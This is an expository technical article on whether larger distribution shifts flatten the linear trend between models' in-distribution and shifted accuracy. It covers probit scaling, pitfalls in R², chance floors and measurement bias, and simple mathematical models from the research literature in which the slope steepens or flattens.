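# Does a larger distribution shift flatten the line between in-distribution and shifted accuracy?

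## The line between two accuracies, and what flattening means

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A classifier trained on daytime photographs of animals may have to label photographs taken at night, and a model fitted to one hospital's tissue slides may receive slides from another hospital that uses a different stain. Accuracy, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly, usually falls under such a shift. Some models lose more than others, but across many models, accuracy on the shifted data is often close to a straight-line function of accuracy on unshifted data.

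The slope of that line matters in practice because it shows how much accuracy on shifted data improves as benchmark accuracy improves. When the line is flat, a better benchmark score brings almost no improvement on shifted data. One hypothesis is that the line stays steep while the shifted inputs remain within the range of the training data, and flattens when models have to extrapolate beyond that range. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the definitions of "slope" and "flat", and on the scale of the plot.

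### Drawing the line

A researcher trains many models on data from one distribution, tests each on two test sets, and draws a scatter plot with one point per model. The horizontal axis shows in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. The vertical axis shows shifted accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different distribution (papers often call this "out-of-distribution" or OOD accuracy). The trend line is the line that best fits the points.

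The hypothesis concerns covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct labelling of each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a photograph of a fox in snow is still a photograph of a fox, even if snow was rare in the training set. The hypothesis is restricted to covariate shift because, if the labels changed meaning, a model that had learned the old meaning well could do worse than one that had learned it badly. The slope would then reflect the relabelling rather than extrapolation.

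Most researchers do not fit the line to percentages directly. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a straight line in percentages has to fail somewhere. They first apply the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. It sends an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, 97.7% to about 2 and 16% to about −1, and it stretches the two ends of the scale without limit. On this probit scale the trend line has the form

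Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + v.

The slope u is the gain in shifted accuracy per unit gain in in-distribution accuracy, with both on the probit scale. The intercept v is the height of the line at an in-distribution accuracy of 50%. Ordinary least squares finds the u and v that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) applies the same calculation to the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels for the shifted data.

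A third number, R², measures how well the line fits the points. It is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

### How the trend came to light

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, found the line while checking whether almost a decade of tuning models against the same test images had inflated benchmark scores. They studied two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). For each they built a new test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

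Models that did better on the old test images gained even more on the new ones. If tuning had caused the drop, later models would have kept gaining on the old images while gaining little on the new ones, and the line would have levelled off. Measured in plain percentages, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the new CIFAR-10 test set, was roughly 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for the slope. Each point gained on CIFAR-10 therefore came with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, the slope on the same scale was 1.11.

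Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern reached. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and fitted lines on the probit scale for a range of shifts. The fits were very tight:

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
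| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (the new ImageNet test set) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects in altered light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |

Within a given shift, most of the usual design and training choices only moved a model along the line. Miller and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 when they varied model size, regularisation and training time, and when they trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the training set. They offered a theorem for a simple Gaussian model of the data as a partial explanation. They also conjectured that for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the probit line predicts the shifted accuracy of conventionally trained models to within one percentage point. They said that not every shift has such a line, and they listed exceptions.

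Older theory gave no reason to expect this linear relationship. Under the standard bounds for learning under shift, a model's two accuracies differ by at most some measure of the distance between the two distributions. These bounds limit the size of the drop, but they don't determine whether different models' accuracies fall on a line, or how steep that line would be.

Since then the line has become a baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already defined a model's "effective robustness" as its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the trend line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In their comparison of 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness added little effective robustness on natural shifts. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which studies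 language models, takes the link with in-distribution performance for granted and calls it "trivial (and arguably uninteresting)". It subtracts the trend first, then looks for correlations between shifted test sets in what remains.

### Lower, looser, flatter

A shift can change the plot in several ways, and people easily mistake one for another.

The line can drop, so that every model loses accuracy but better models keep their advantage. For example, Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate photographs. The sets differed in how many human annotators had agreed that an image showed its class. Average accuracy ranged from 2.1 points above that on the original benchmark, for the set with the most agreement, to 11.8 points below it. A straight line still fitted well for all three sets, even though average accuracy varied by about 14 points.

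The points can scatter, which makes in-distribution accuracy a poor guide to shifted accuracy. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from training, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the shifted test set. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports another case, under a shift in how labels are distributed across the sources of the data. It measures accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed spread out vertically on the plot, with no strong correlation between the two scores.

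The slope can instead fall towards zero, and only this change is flattening. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy then have a much smaller advantage under shift, or none. A flat line isn't necessarily low. It is equally flat whether every model scores about 80% under shift or every model scores 5%.

R² is a poor instrument for telling these apart, though it is the usual one; *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, notes that researchers generally judge the presence and strength of the trend by it. The difficulty is arithmetical. Write s for the standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy across the models and e for the typical vertical distance of a point from the line, both on the probit scale. Then

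R² = u²s² / (u²s² + e²).

If s = 0.5 and e = 0.1, R² is 0.96 with a slope of 1, 0.50 with a slope of 0.2, and zero with a slope of 0, even though the points lie equally close to the line in all three cases. A fall in R² under a large shift may therefore mean that the points have scattered, that the line has flattened, or both. Telling these apart requires the slope with its confidence interval and the size of the residuals.

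The slope can also become negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, give the example of object classes that appear with certain backgrounds in the training data and with swapped backgrounds in the shifted data. The more a model relies on the background, the higher its in-distribution accuracy and the lower its shifted accuracy. The paper also reports negative slopes in real datasets, including Camelyon17. The flattening hypothesis covers only cases where in-distribution gains fail to carry over, not cases where they come with lower shifted accuracy.

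### One slope, many appearances

The choice of scale can create flattening or hide it. Suppose the probit slope is 1 for a series of shifts, so the line doesn't flatten on the probit scale and only the intercept changes. The table shows accuracies for two models that score 90% and 95% in-distribution.

| Intercept | Shifted accuracy, 90% model | Shifted accuracy, 95% model | Points gained per in-distribution point |
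|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 1.0 |
| −1 | 61% | 74% | 2.6 |
| −2 | 24% | 36% | 2.5 |
| −3 | 4% | 9% | 0.9 |
| −4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.1 |

The row for an intercept of −1 follows from the probits of 90% and 95%, which are 1.28 and 1.64. Subtracting 1 gives 0.28 and 0.64, which Φ converts back to 61% and 74%. With an intercept of −3, the same steps give −1.72 and −1.36, or 4% and 9%.

On the probit scale, the trend neither steepens under mild shifts nor collapses under severe ones, though it appears to do both in the last column. This is because the cumulative normal curve is steep in the middle and shallow in the tails, so a fixed step on the probit scale corresponds to many percentage points near 50% and very few near 0% or 100%. The slope in percentages at a given point equals u · φ(b) / φ(a), where φ is the normal density, a is the probit of the in-distribution accuracy and b is the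 probit of the shifted accuracy.

Suppose instead that the line is flatter, with a probit slope of 0.2 and an intercept chosen so that the 90% model again scores 61% under shift. The 95% model now scores about 64%. A five-point gain in in-distribution accuracy therefore adds about three points under shift, compared with thirteen on the previous line.

The raw slope also depends on which models one plots. Along the line with slope 1 and intercept −1, raising in-distribution accuracy from 50% to 60% raises shifted accuracy from about 16% to 23%, or 0.7 points for each in-distribution point. Between 90% and 95%, the increase is 2.6 points for each in-distribution point. Two researchers working in percentages would therefore see quite different trends if one plotted weak models and the other plotted strong ones.

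Real results show the same thing. The slopes for CIFAR-10.1 and the new ImageNet test set are 1.69 and 1.11 in raw accuracy, but they are nearly equal on the probit scale. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested, the strongest fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the weakest from 83.3% to 67.9%. A probit line through these two points has a slope of about 1.04 and passes within about one and a half points of the models in between, such as an early convolutional network at 88.5% and 77.5%. For ImageNet, a probit line through the best network (82.9% and 72.2%) and a much older method (35.1% and 24.1%) has a slope of about 0.97. The raw slopes differ because the CIFAR-10 models have higher in-distribution accuracy, where each percentage point is a larger step on the probit scale.

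The percentage line for CIFAR-10.1 could not hold over a wide range. It predicts zero accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with an original accuracy of 43%, which is far better than guessing among ten classes. Recht and colleagues found that the probit line described their ImageNet models better once they included weak older methods, so that the accuracies spanned about 60 points.

The probit scale is a convention that happens to straighten many trends, so a hypothesis about slopes is partly a hypothesis about that convention. Still, a slope in percentages is weak evidence for or against flattening, because it can change while the probit slope stays constant. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply changes of style and weather at graded strengths, and fitted lines to the accuracies of 16 ImageNet-trained classifiers. For a graffiti style, the slope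 was larger at the strongest setting than with no shift, which looks like the reverse of flattening. But if the accuracies are plain percentages, the upper rows of the table would lead us to expect the same increase from a constant probit slope.

### Floors and narrow ranges

Even on the probit scale, a line can look flat because shifted accuracy is close to chance. The transform stretches the scale towards zero accuracy, but a classifier that guesses among C equally common classes scores about 1/C, which is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. Near this floor, the points level off whatever the underlying trend. In the table's row with intercept −3, shifted accuracy should rise from 4% to 9%. That rise is visible on a thousand-class problem, but on a ten-class problem both values are below chance, so real models would score around 10% and the line would look flat.

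ImageNet-A shows a floor in real data. It contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for its 200 classes. Above that level, each further point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, and they fitted the two ranges separately. Had they tested only the weaker models, they would have seen a flat line and might have concluded that the shift was too severe for any accuracy to carry over. The floor came from how people had selected the images, and better models scored above it within a few years.

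Artificially weak models cause a related problem. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that sometimes gives a good model's answer and sometimes a random label. As the share of random labels grows, both of its accuracies move towards chance along a straight line in percentages, which is a curve on the probit scale. For example, a ten-class model with 95% in-distribution and 74% shifted accuracy drops to 52.5% and 42% when random guesses replace half of its answers. The trend with slope 1 and intercept −1 would put a 52.5% model at about 17% under shift, so the half-random model lies far above it. A probit line through the original and half-random models has a slope of little more than 0.5, and this apparent flattening comes entirely from the half-random model.

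A narrow range of accuracies among the models can also flatten the fitted line. Test sets are finite, so every measured accuracy has some error. Vertical error scatters the points without changing the slope on average, but horizontal error biases the slope towards zero. On a test set of 10,000 images, a model whose true accuracy is 95% has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies also differ by only about that much, and the shifted test set consists of different images, the fitted slope will be roughly half its real value. If their accuracies were spread over twenty points instead, the bias would be negligible. Several groups of modern classifiers come close to the narrow case. For example, most of the ImageNet-trained networks in the tables of Dünkel and colleagues score between 87% and 94% on unshifted images.

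The choice of models can change the shape of the plot. Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 for one to ten rounds each. Within a single network, more rounds tended to raise in-distribution accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. When they plotted all ten networks together but kept only the models with ten rounds, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical streak. They argue that earlier studies sampled too little of the space of possible models. A trend line therefore depends on both the pair of distributions and the family of models, so slopes can be safely compared across shifts only if the family stays the same.

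### The hypothesis in four premises

These distinctions let us separate the hypothesis into four claims. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce.

1. Shifts can be put in order, either by whether the shifted inputs lie inside the support of the training distribution or by some measure of how large the shift is.
2. When the shifted inputs lie inside the support, gains in in-distribution accuracy carry over and the slope is steep.
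3. When the shifted inputs lie outside it, gains do not carry over and the slope is close to zero.
4. A distance measured between the training data and the shifted data should therefore predict the slope.

Premise 1 allows two orderings of shifts, and they can differ. If 1% of the training photographs show snow and 99% of the test photographs do, the shift is enormous by most measures, but it stays inside the support of the training distribution. If no training photographs show snow and 5% of the test photographs do, the shift is small on average, but those snow photographs are of a kind that the models have never had to learn.

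Premise 2 is a claim about how models improve in practice. Inside the support, both accuracies are averages over the same kinds of input with different weights, so a model that improves on every kind of input must improve on both. A model that improves on only some kinds may gain much less on the shifted test set. Suppose the training distribution is 90% daytime photographs and 10% night photographs, and the shifted test set reverses the proportions. If better models improve only on daytime images, each point of daytime accuracy adds 0.9 points to in-distribution accuracy and 0.1 to shifted accuracy. The slope is then about 0.11 when both accuracies are plotted as percentages, even though the shifted test set stays inside the support.

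The motivation for Premise 3 is equally natural. Training data don't directly constrain a model's answers to inputs outside their range, so a model that scores higher inside that range need not answer better outside it. But this lack of constraint could just as well produce scatter, with some models extrapolating well and others badly for reasons unrelated to their in-distribution accuracy. It could also produce neither scatter nor a flatter line, if whatever makes a model more accurate on familiar data, such as features that capture an object's shape rather than its background, also helps on unfamiliar data.

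Premise 4 follows from the other three only if we also assume that the chosen distance grows when test inputs leave the support and stays small when they do not. It also risks being circular. Teney and colleagues, summarizing patterns from earlier work, pair a rising line with mild shift and a horizontal line at low accuracy with severe shift. That nearly states the hypothesis, but if "severe" only means that every model did badly, it predicts nothing. The distance therefore has to be measured from the data before anyone looks at the shifted accuracies.

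Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove a theorem that links the size of a shift to how closely accuracies follow a line. They start from the observation that image classifiers make similar mistakes, in that a more accurate model usually gets right nearly everything that a less accurate one does. Among the 66 ImageNet models they examined, the chance that the weaker of two models was right on an image where the stronger was wrong stayed below 9%. In the idealised case where that never happens, they prove that the accuracies must lie near a line unless the shift is large. They measure the size of a shift by comparing how often each pattern of right and wrong answers among three models occurs under the two distributions. The theorem allows larger departures from the line as the shift grows, but it does not imply that the line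 becomes flatter. A large shift in their sense is compatible with a steep trend, a flat one or no trend at all.

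## Mathematical models of how the slope depends on the shift

One can calculate the slope exactly in a few settings that are far simpler than photographs or tissue slides. These calculations separate the properties of a shift that change the slope from those that only lower or scatter the points. With two Gaussian classes, a shift that weakens the signal flattens the line. In linear regression, however, a harder shift makes the line steeper, as long as the training inputs vary in every direction that the test inputs do.

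### Two classes with Gaussian noise

Miller and colleagues offered a theorem as a partial explanation of the trend. It concerns two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. In the training distribution, an input of class y is the vector yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so μ is the signal that distinguishes the classes. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θᵀx and predicts the class that matches its sign.

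For an input of class y, the quantity y·θᵀx has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ. The classifier is right when this quantity is positive, so

in-distribution accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) ).

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the ratio of signal to noise along the direction θ. The shift multiplies the signal by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds to the signal a component βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these changes into the formula gives

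Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term differs from model to model, but it is small when d is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and the inner product of the two unit vectors is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the last term is no larger than (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d). The bound requires that the classifier does not depend on Δ, which holds for any classifier trained only on unshifted data.

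Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, the last term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, or 1.3 percentage points for a model with 81.5% shifted accuracy. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers also fell on the predicted line, although the theorem covers only linear ones.

The next table applies the formula to models with 90% and 95% in-distribution accuracy, with γ = 1 and no random component.

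| α (probit slope) | Shifted accuracy, 90% model | Shifted accuracy, 95% model | Points gained per in-distribution point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 87.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 68.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 56.5% | 0.3 |

When accuracy is plotted in percentages, a moderate loss of signal makes the line look steeper than it was without a shift. For this pair of models, the raw slope drops below 1 only when α reaches about 0.4, and by then the probit slope has fallen by more than half.

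The line flattens because the classes overlap more, not because the shifted inputs leave the support of the training distribution. A Gaussian distribution has positive density at every point in space, so the shifted inputs stay inside that support for any α and γ.

The shift in this model can change the relation between inputs and labels, but the slope can be low even under pure covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. In the training distribution, an input x belongs to class +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2μᵀx/σ²)). After a shift with no random component, the exponent becomes −2αμᵀx/(γ²σ²). The two probabilities agree exactly when α = γ², which makes the slope α/γ equal to γ. If γ = 0.3 and α = 0.09, for instance, the shift is pure covariate shift and the slope is 0.3. The test inputs then lie close to the boundary between the classes, where both labels are almost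 equally likely and even the best possible classifier does badly. Premise 2, which says that the slope is steep inside the support, is therefore false in general. It could still hold for tasks with nearly unambiguous labels, such as recognizing a fox in a clear photograph.

The model is also hard to reconcile with Premise 4, that a distance between the distributions should predict the slope. In the simulation μ has length 1, so the shift shortens the signal by 0.3 and moves it by 0.5 in a random direction. The random move is larger than the shortening, but it only adds scatter and does not change the slope. The direction of the move matters more than its length. When Miller and colleagues chose Δ to work against one particular classifier, they gave it a length of only 0.03, which lowers that classifier's probit by about 0.47, roughly ten times the typical effect of a random Δ of length 1.

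The model's line always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, so it can flatten only if every classifier's shifted accuracy moves towards chance. The model cannot produce a line that is lower but equally steep, such as the one for CIFAR-10.1, which has a probit slope near 1 and an intercept of about −0.5.

### Uneven noise breaks the line

The theorem assumes that the noise has the same strength in every direction. Suppose instead that it has a covariance matrix Σ with unequal variances, and that the shift adds independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate, like static on a photograph. The two probits become

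θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) in distribution, and θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²) under the shift.

A straight line through the origin requires the ratio of the two plotted values to be the same for every classifier. This ratio depends on ‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ, which varies with θ unless Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Miller and colleagues' simulation of this case shows how large the effect can be. It has 500 coordinates, of which 490 have variance 1/2 and ten have variance 1/200, and the shift adds 1/8 to each variance. A classifier that uses only the ten low-variance coordinates has its noise variance multiplied by 26, so the probit of its accuracy shrinks by a factor of about 5. One that uses only the other 490 has its noise variance multiplied by 1.25, so its probit falls by about a tenth. If the first classifier starts at 95% accuracy and the second at 90%, they end at about 63% and 87%.

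The best in-distribution models rely on the low-variance coordinates, which added noise corrupts most. In the simulation, the most robust linear models had a strong penalty on ‖θ‖², which discourages large weights on a few coordinates. If the shift multiplies the whole covariance by a constant, the ratio is again the same for every classifier, so the accuracies fall on a line. This agrees with the tighter fit Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 when the added noise had the same covariance as the images.

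When the added noise is uneven, a larger shift first scatters the points around the line. The line flattens only when the shift is so extreme that the noise overwhelms the signal for every classifier and all their accuracies approach 50%.

### Difficulty and shared mistakes

Recht and colleagues proposed a model that does not describe the inputs at all. Each image has a difficulty, and each classifier has a skill, a single number that sets its chance of labelling an image of a given difficulty correctly. Difficulties follow a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s on the original test set and m′ and s′ on the shifted one. If a classifier of skill k labels an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(k − t), its average accuracy is Φ((k − m)/√(1 + s²)). Writing the same formula for the shifted set and eliminating k gives

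Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = [√(1 + s²) / √(1 + s′²)] · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (m − m′)/√(1 + s′²).

The slope is a ratio of spreads, and the average difficulty affects only the intercept, so a shift can make every image harder without flattening the line. For example, if s and s′ are both 1 and the average difficulty rises by 1, the probit slope is exactly 1, but a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 72% and a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 83%.

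If the spread of difficulty grows from 1 to 3, the slope drops to 0.45. A test set with a very wide spread consists mostly of images that nearly every model gets right and images that nearly every model gets wrong. Few images separate better models from worse ones, so the line is flat, and this can happen at 80% accuracy as well as at 20%. In this model, extrapolation flattens the line only if it divides the images into those that nearly all models get right and those that nearly all get wrong. The probit slopes near 1 for CIFAR-10.1 and the new ImageNet test set suggest that difficulty was spread about equally on the old and new images.

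An earlier version of the model had just two groups of images, easy and hard, and treated the shift as a change in their proportions. It gives a straight line when accuracy is plotted in percentages, whereas real results are straighter on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues object that neither version makes clear what "hardness" corresponds to in an actual image. They add that neither these models nor their own can predict which real shifts will produce a straight line.

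The overlap between models' mistakes, by contrast, is measurable. In the idealised case of Mania and Sra, where the better of two models gets right everything that the weaker one does, the gap between their accuracies is the share of images that only the better model gets right. If the same holds after the shift, the raw slope between them is

share of such images in the shifted test set ÷ share of such images in the original test set.

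The slope is zero when the shifted test set contains no images of the kind that better models classify correctly and weaker models don't, or when the better models no longer classify such images correctly.

Mania and Sra's measure of shift size limits how much such shares can change. Between ImageNet and its new test set, the share of each pattern of right and wrong answers among three models fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from additional changes of less than one percentage point. If the models' mistakes were perfectly nested on ImageNet, these limits would put the raw slope from the weakest to the strongest model at about 0.65 to 1.4. Recht and colleagues measured a slope of 1.11. A flat line therefore requires a large shift by this measure, which gives the hypothesis some support.

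The converse does not hold. Mania and Sra construct three models with nested mistakes whose accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 50%, 90% and 90% after the shift. The trend is very steep between the first two and flat between the last two. A small shift is also not enough for a straight line if the models err independently. In another of their examples, the shift is as small as the one between the two ImageNet test sets, but accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model is 16 points below the line through the other two. If the models' mistakes had been nested, it would have been within 5.5 points of that line.

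The measure is also less useful for testing Premise 4 because it cannot predict the slope in advance. Computing it requires knowing which shifted images each model gets right.

### A harder shift can make the line steeper

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, reach a result that runs against the hypothesis. Their task is regression, in which a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the true value. Inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ in training and Σ* in testing, and the same linear rule produces the outputs in both, so this is pure covariate shift. For ordinary least squares with n₀ input dimensions, m training examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected test error is

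σ² · n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) · tr(Σ*Σ⁻¹)/n₀.

The last factor is the normalized trace of Σ*Σ⁻¹, which is the ratio of test variance to training variance averaged over the principal directions of the training data. It equals 1 without a shift, so the shifted error is the in-distribution error multiplied by this trace. Models trained on different numbers of examples therefore lie on a straight line through the origin, with the trace as its slope.

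Tripuraneni and colleagues use a family of shifts whose effect is easy to compute. In one case, a quarter of the directions have a training variance of 3 and the rest have 1/3.

| Shift | Test variance, well-covered directions | Test variance, poorly covered directions | Slope of the error line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.73 |
| Easy | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.6 |

The total variance is the same in all three rows, and every shift stays inside the support. The hard shift has the steepest line and the easy shift the flattest. Least squares estimates a coefficient poorly in a direction where the training inputs hardly vary, and test inputs that vary a lot in that direction magnify the error. More training data reduces all these errors by the same proportion, so the largest errors shrink most in absolute terms.

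This is consistent with the result for Gaussian classes, because the errors have different causes. The shift in the classification model removes signal that every classifier needs, while the shift in the regression model leaves the signal intact and magnifies estimation errors, which are smaller in better models. The slope also depends on the scale of the axes. On logarithmic axes, the regression line has a slope of exactly 1 under all of these shifts, because multiplying all errors by a constant only moves the line up or down.

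The same paper orders shifts by difficulty without referring to any model. Shift B is harder than shift A if A's total test variance is no larger than B's and the ratio of A's test variance to B's never falls from the least to the most varied directions of the training data. Roughly, B puts more of the test variance in directions in which the training data vary little. Premise 4 needs a measure of this kind, one that can be computed from the inputs alone.

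However, many pairs of shifts satisfy the conditions in neither direction, so the order is only partial. Which shift in such a pair is harder can depend on the model. Tripuraneni and colleagues show one pair whose error curves cross as the model grows, so that one shift is harder for small models and the other for large ones. Premise 1, that shifts can be put in order, therefore holds only partly even in this very simple setting. The guarantee that a harder shift brings a larger error also requires that the shift leave the overall variance unchanged and that label noise be low.

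A similar linear relation provably holds for random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained and the first-layer weights keep their random starting values. As the number of features varies, the shifted error is a linear function of the in-distribution error, with a slope of at least 1 when the shift is hard and at most 1 when it is easy.

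The linear relation is exact for models with no regularization and more features than training examples, in the limit where the numbers of examples, dimensions and features grow in proportion. With fewer features than examples, the points follow a curve, because very small models do about equally badly on both distributions. A longer version of the work, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021), adds that the relation remains approximately linear with some regularization.

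To check the theory against real data, they plot the accuracy of ImageNet models on two altered test sets. The slope is 1.37 for greyscale images, which they class as hard, and 0.95 for images on which human annotators strongly agreed, which they class as easy. The harder set has the steeper slope, as the theory predicts, but these slopes are for accuracy in percentages, so they do not show that the probit line became steeper.

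Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, provide better evidence that the ratio of test to training variance matters outside the idealized limit. They prove finite-sample bounds containing the same ratios for linear models with more input dimensions than training examples. In their experiments on real images, such models were more accurate on blurred images than on unaltered ones, and less accurate on images with added noise. Images vary little in their fine detail, and blur reduces that variance further while noise increases it.

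### Directions missing from the training data

The regression formulas so far don't cover extrapolation, because they use the inverse Σ⁻¹, which exists only if the training inputs vary in every direction. The calculation in this subsection, which is not from Tripuraneni and colleagues, extends the least-squares example to directions in which the training inputs don't vary.

Suppose the training inputs have equal variance in some directions and none in the others. The test inputs have the same total variance, but a fraction q of it lies in the directions absent from training. The error then has two parts.

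- In the seen directions, the test variance is 1 − q times the training variance, so this part equals (1 − q) times the in-distribution error.
- In the unseen directions, the training data contain no information about the coefficients. Of all the solutions that fit the data equally well, least squares conventionally takes the one with the smallest weights, which sets these coefficients to zero. The error is then the full contribution that the unseen directions make to the output, and it is the same for every model.

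Together,

shifted error = (1 − q) · in-distribution error + q · C,

where C is the error of a model that predicts zero everywhere, if true coefficients are equally large on average in seen and unseen directions. The slope is 1 − q. Take C = 1 and two models with in-distribution errors of 0.4 and 0.1. With q = 0.5, their shifted errors are 0.70 and 0.55. With q = 0.9, they are 0.94 and 0.91, and with q = 1 both are 1. Full extrapolation gives a perfectly flat line, as Premise 3 says.

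The result assumes that what a model learns in the seen directions does not help it in the unseen ones, which may not hold for real tasks. If better models also transfer more to the unseen directions, the error from those directions is no longer constant and the slope does not fall to zero.

Equal training variance also matters. Suppose the seen part of the test data follows the hard shift in the table above, scaled down by 1 − q, where q is the share of test variance in unseen directions. The slope is then 2.73 × (1 − q). It is still 1.37 when q is 0.5, and it drops below 1 only when q exceeds about 0.63. The line can therefore be steeper than with no shift even when much of the task is extrapolation.

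In these formulas, the least-squares slope grows without limit as the training variance in some direction shrinks towards zero, but a direction with exactly zero variance contributes nothing to the slope. Penalizing large weights removes this jump. Suppose the true coefficients have variance 1, the penalty has the best strength for the noise, and each direction can be treated separately. The expected squared error of a coefficient is then σ²/(σ² + nλ), where σ² is the noise variance, λ is the training variance in that direction, and n is the number of training examples per direction.

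The next table uses σ² = 0.1 and compares a model with n = 10 to one with n = 100. Most directions have training variance 1, and these determine the in-distribution error, which falls from 0.0099 to 0.0010. The shifted test inputs vary only in a few other directions, whose training variance is in the first column.

| Training variance in the test directions | Shifted error, n = 10 | Shifted error, n = 100 | Slope of the error line |
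|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the training data become sparser in the test directions, the line first becomes much steeper and then flattens. A researcher would therefore conclude that larger shifts steepen the line or flatten it, depending on whether they examined only mild shifts or only extreme ones.

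The table also shows that a direction can be inside the support and still have almost the same effect on these two models as an absent one, as happens when its training variance is one millionth. With enough further data, the direction would become learnable and the line would steepen again. The bounds of Mallinar and colleagues show a similar effect. In directions with very little training variance, their lower bound on one part of the error is proportional to the test variance times the squared true coefficient, which is the error a model would incur by ignoring those directions.

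### Predictions far from the training data

The line in the regression example is flat because every model makes the same uninformative prediction about the unseen part of the input. Classifiers can also produce a flat line if their answers become constant far from the training data. If every model answers "cat" for such inputs, each scores the share of cats among them, however accurate it is elsewhere. If all C classes are equally common, the models can give different constant answers and still each score 1/C. With unequal classes, different constant answers would score differently, and the points would scatter.

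If a fraction q of the test inputs lies far from the training data and each model gives all of those inputs the same answer, while accuracy on the rest is unchanged, the slope in percentages is again 1 − q. The line can flatten more on the probit scale. With ten equally common classes and q = 0.5, models with 90% and 95% in-distribution accuracy score 50% and 52.5% on the shifted test set, so the slope is 0.5 in percentages and about 0.17 on the probit scale.

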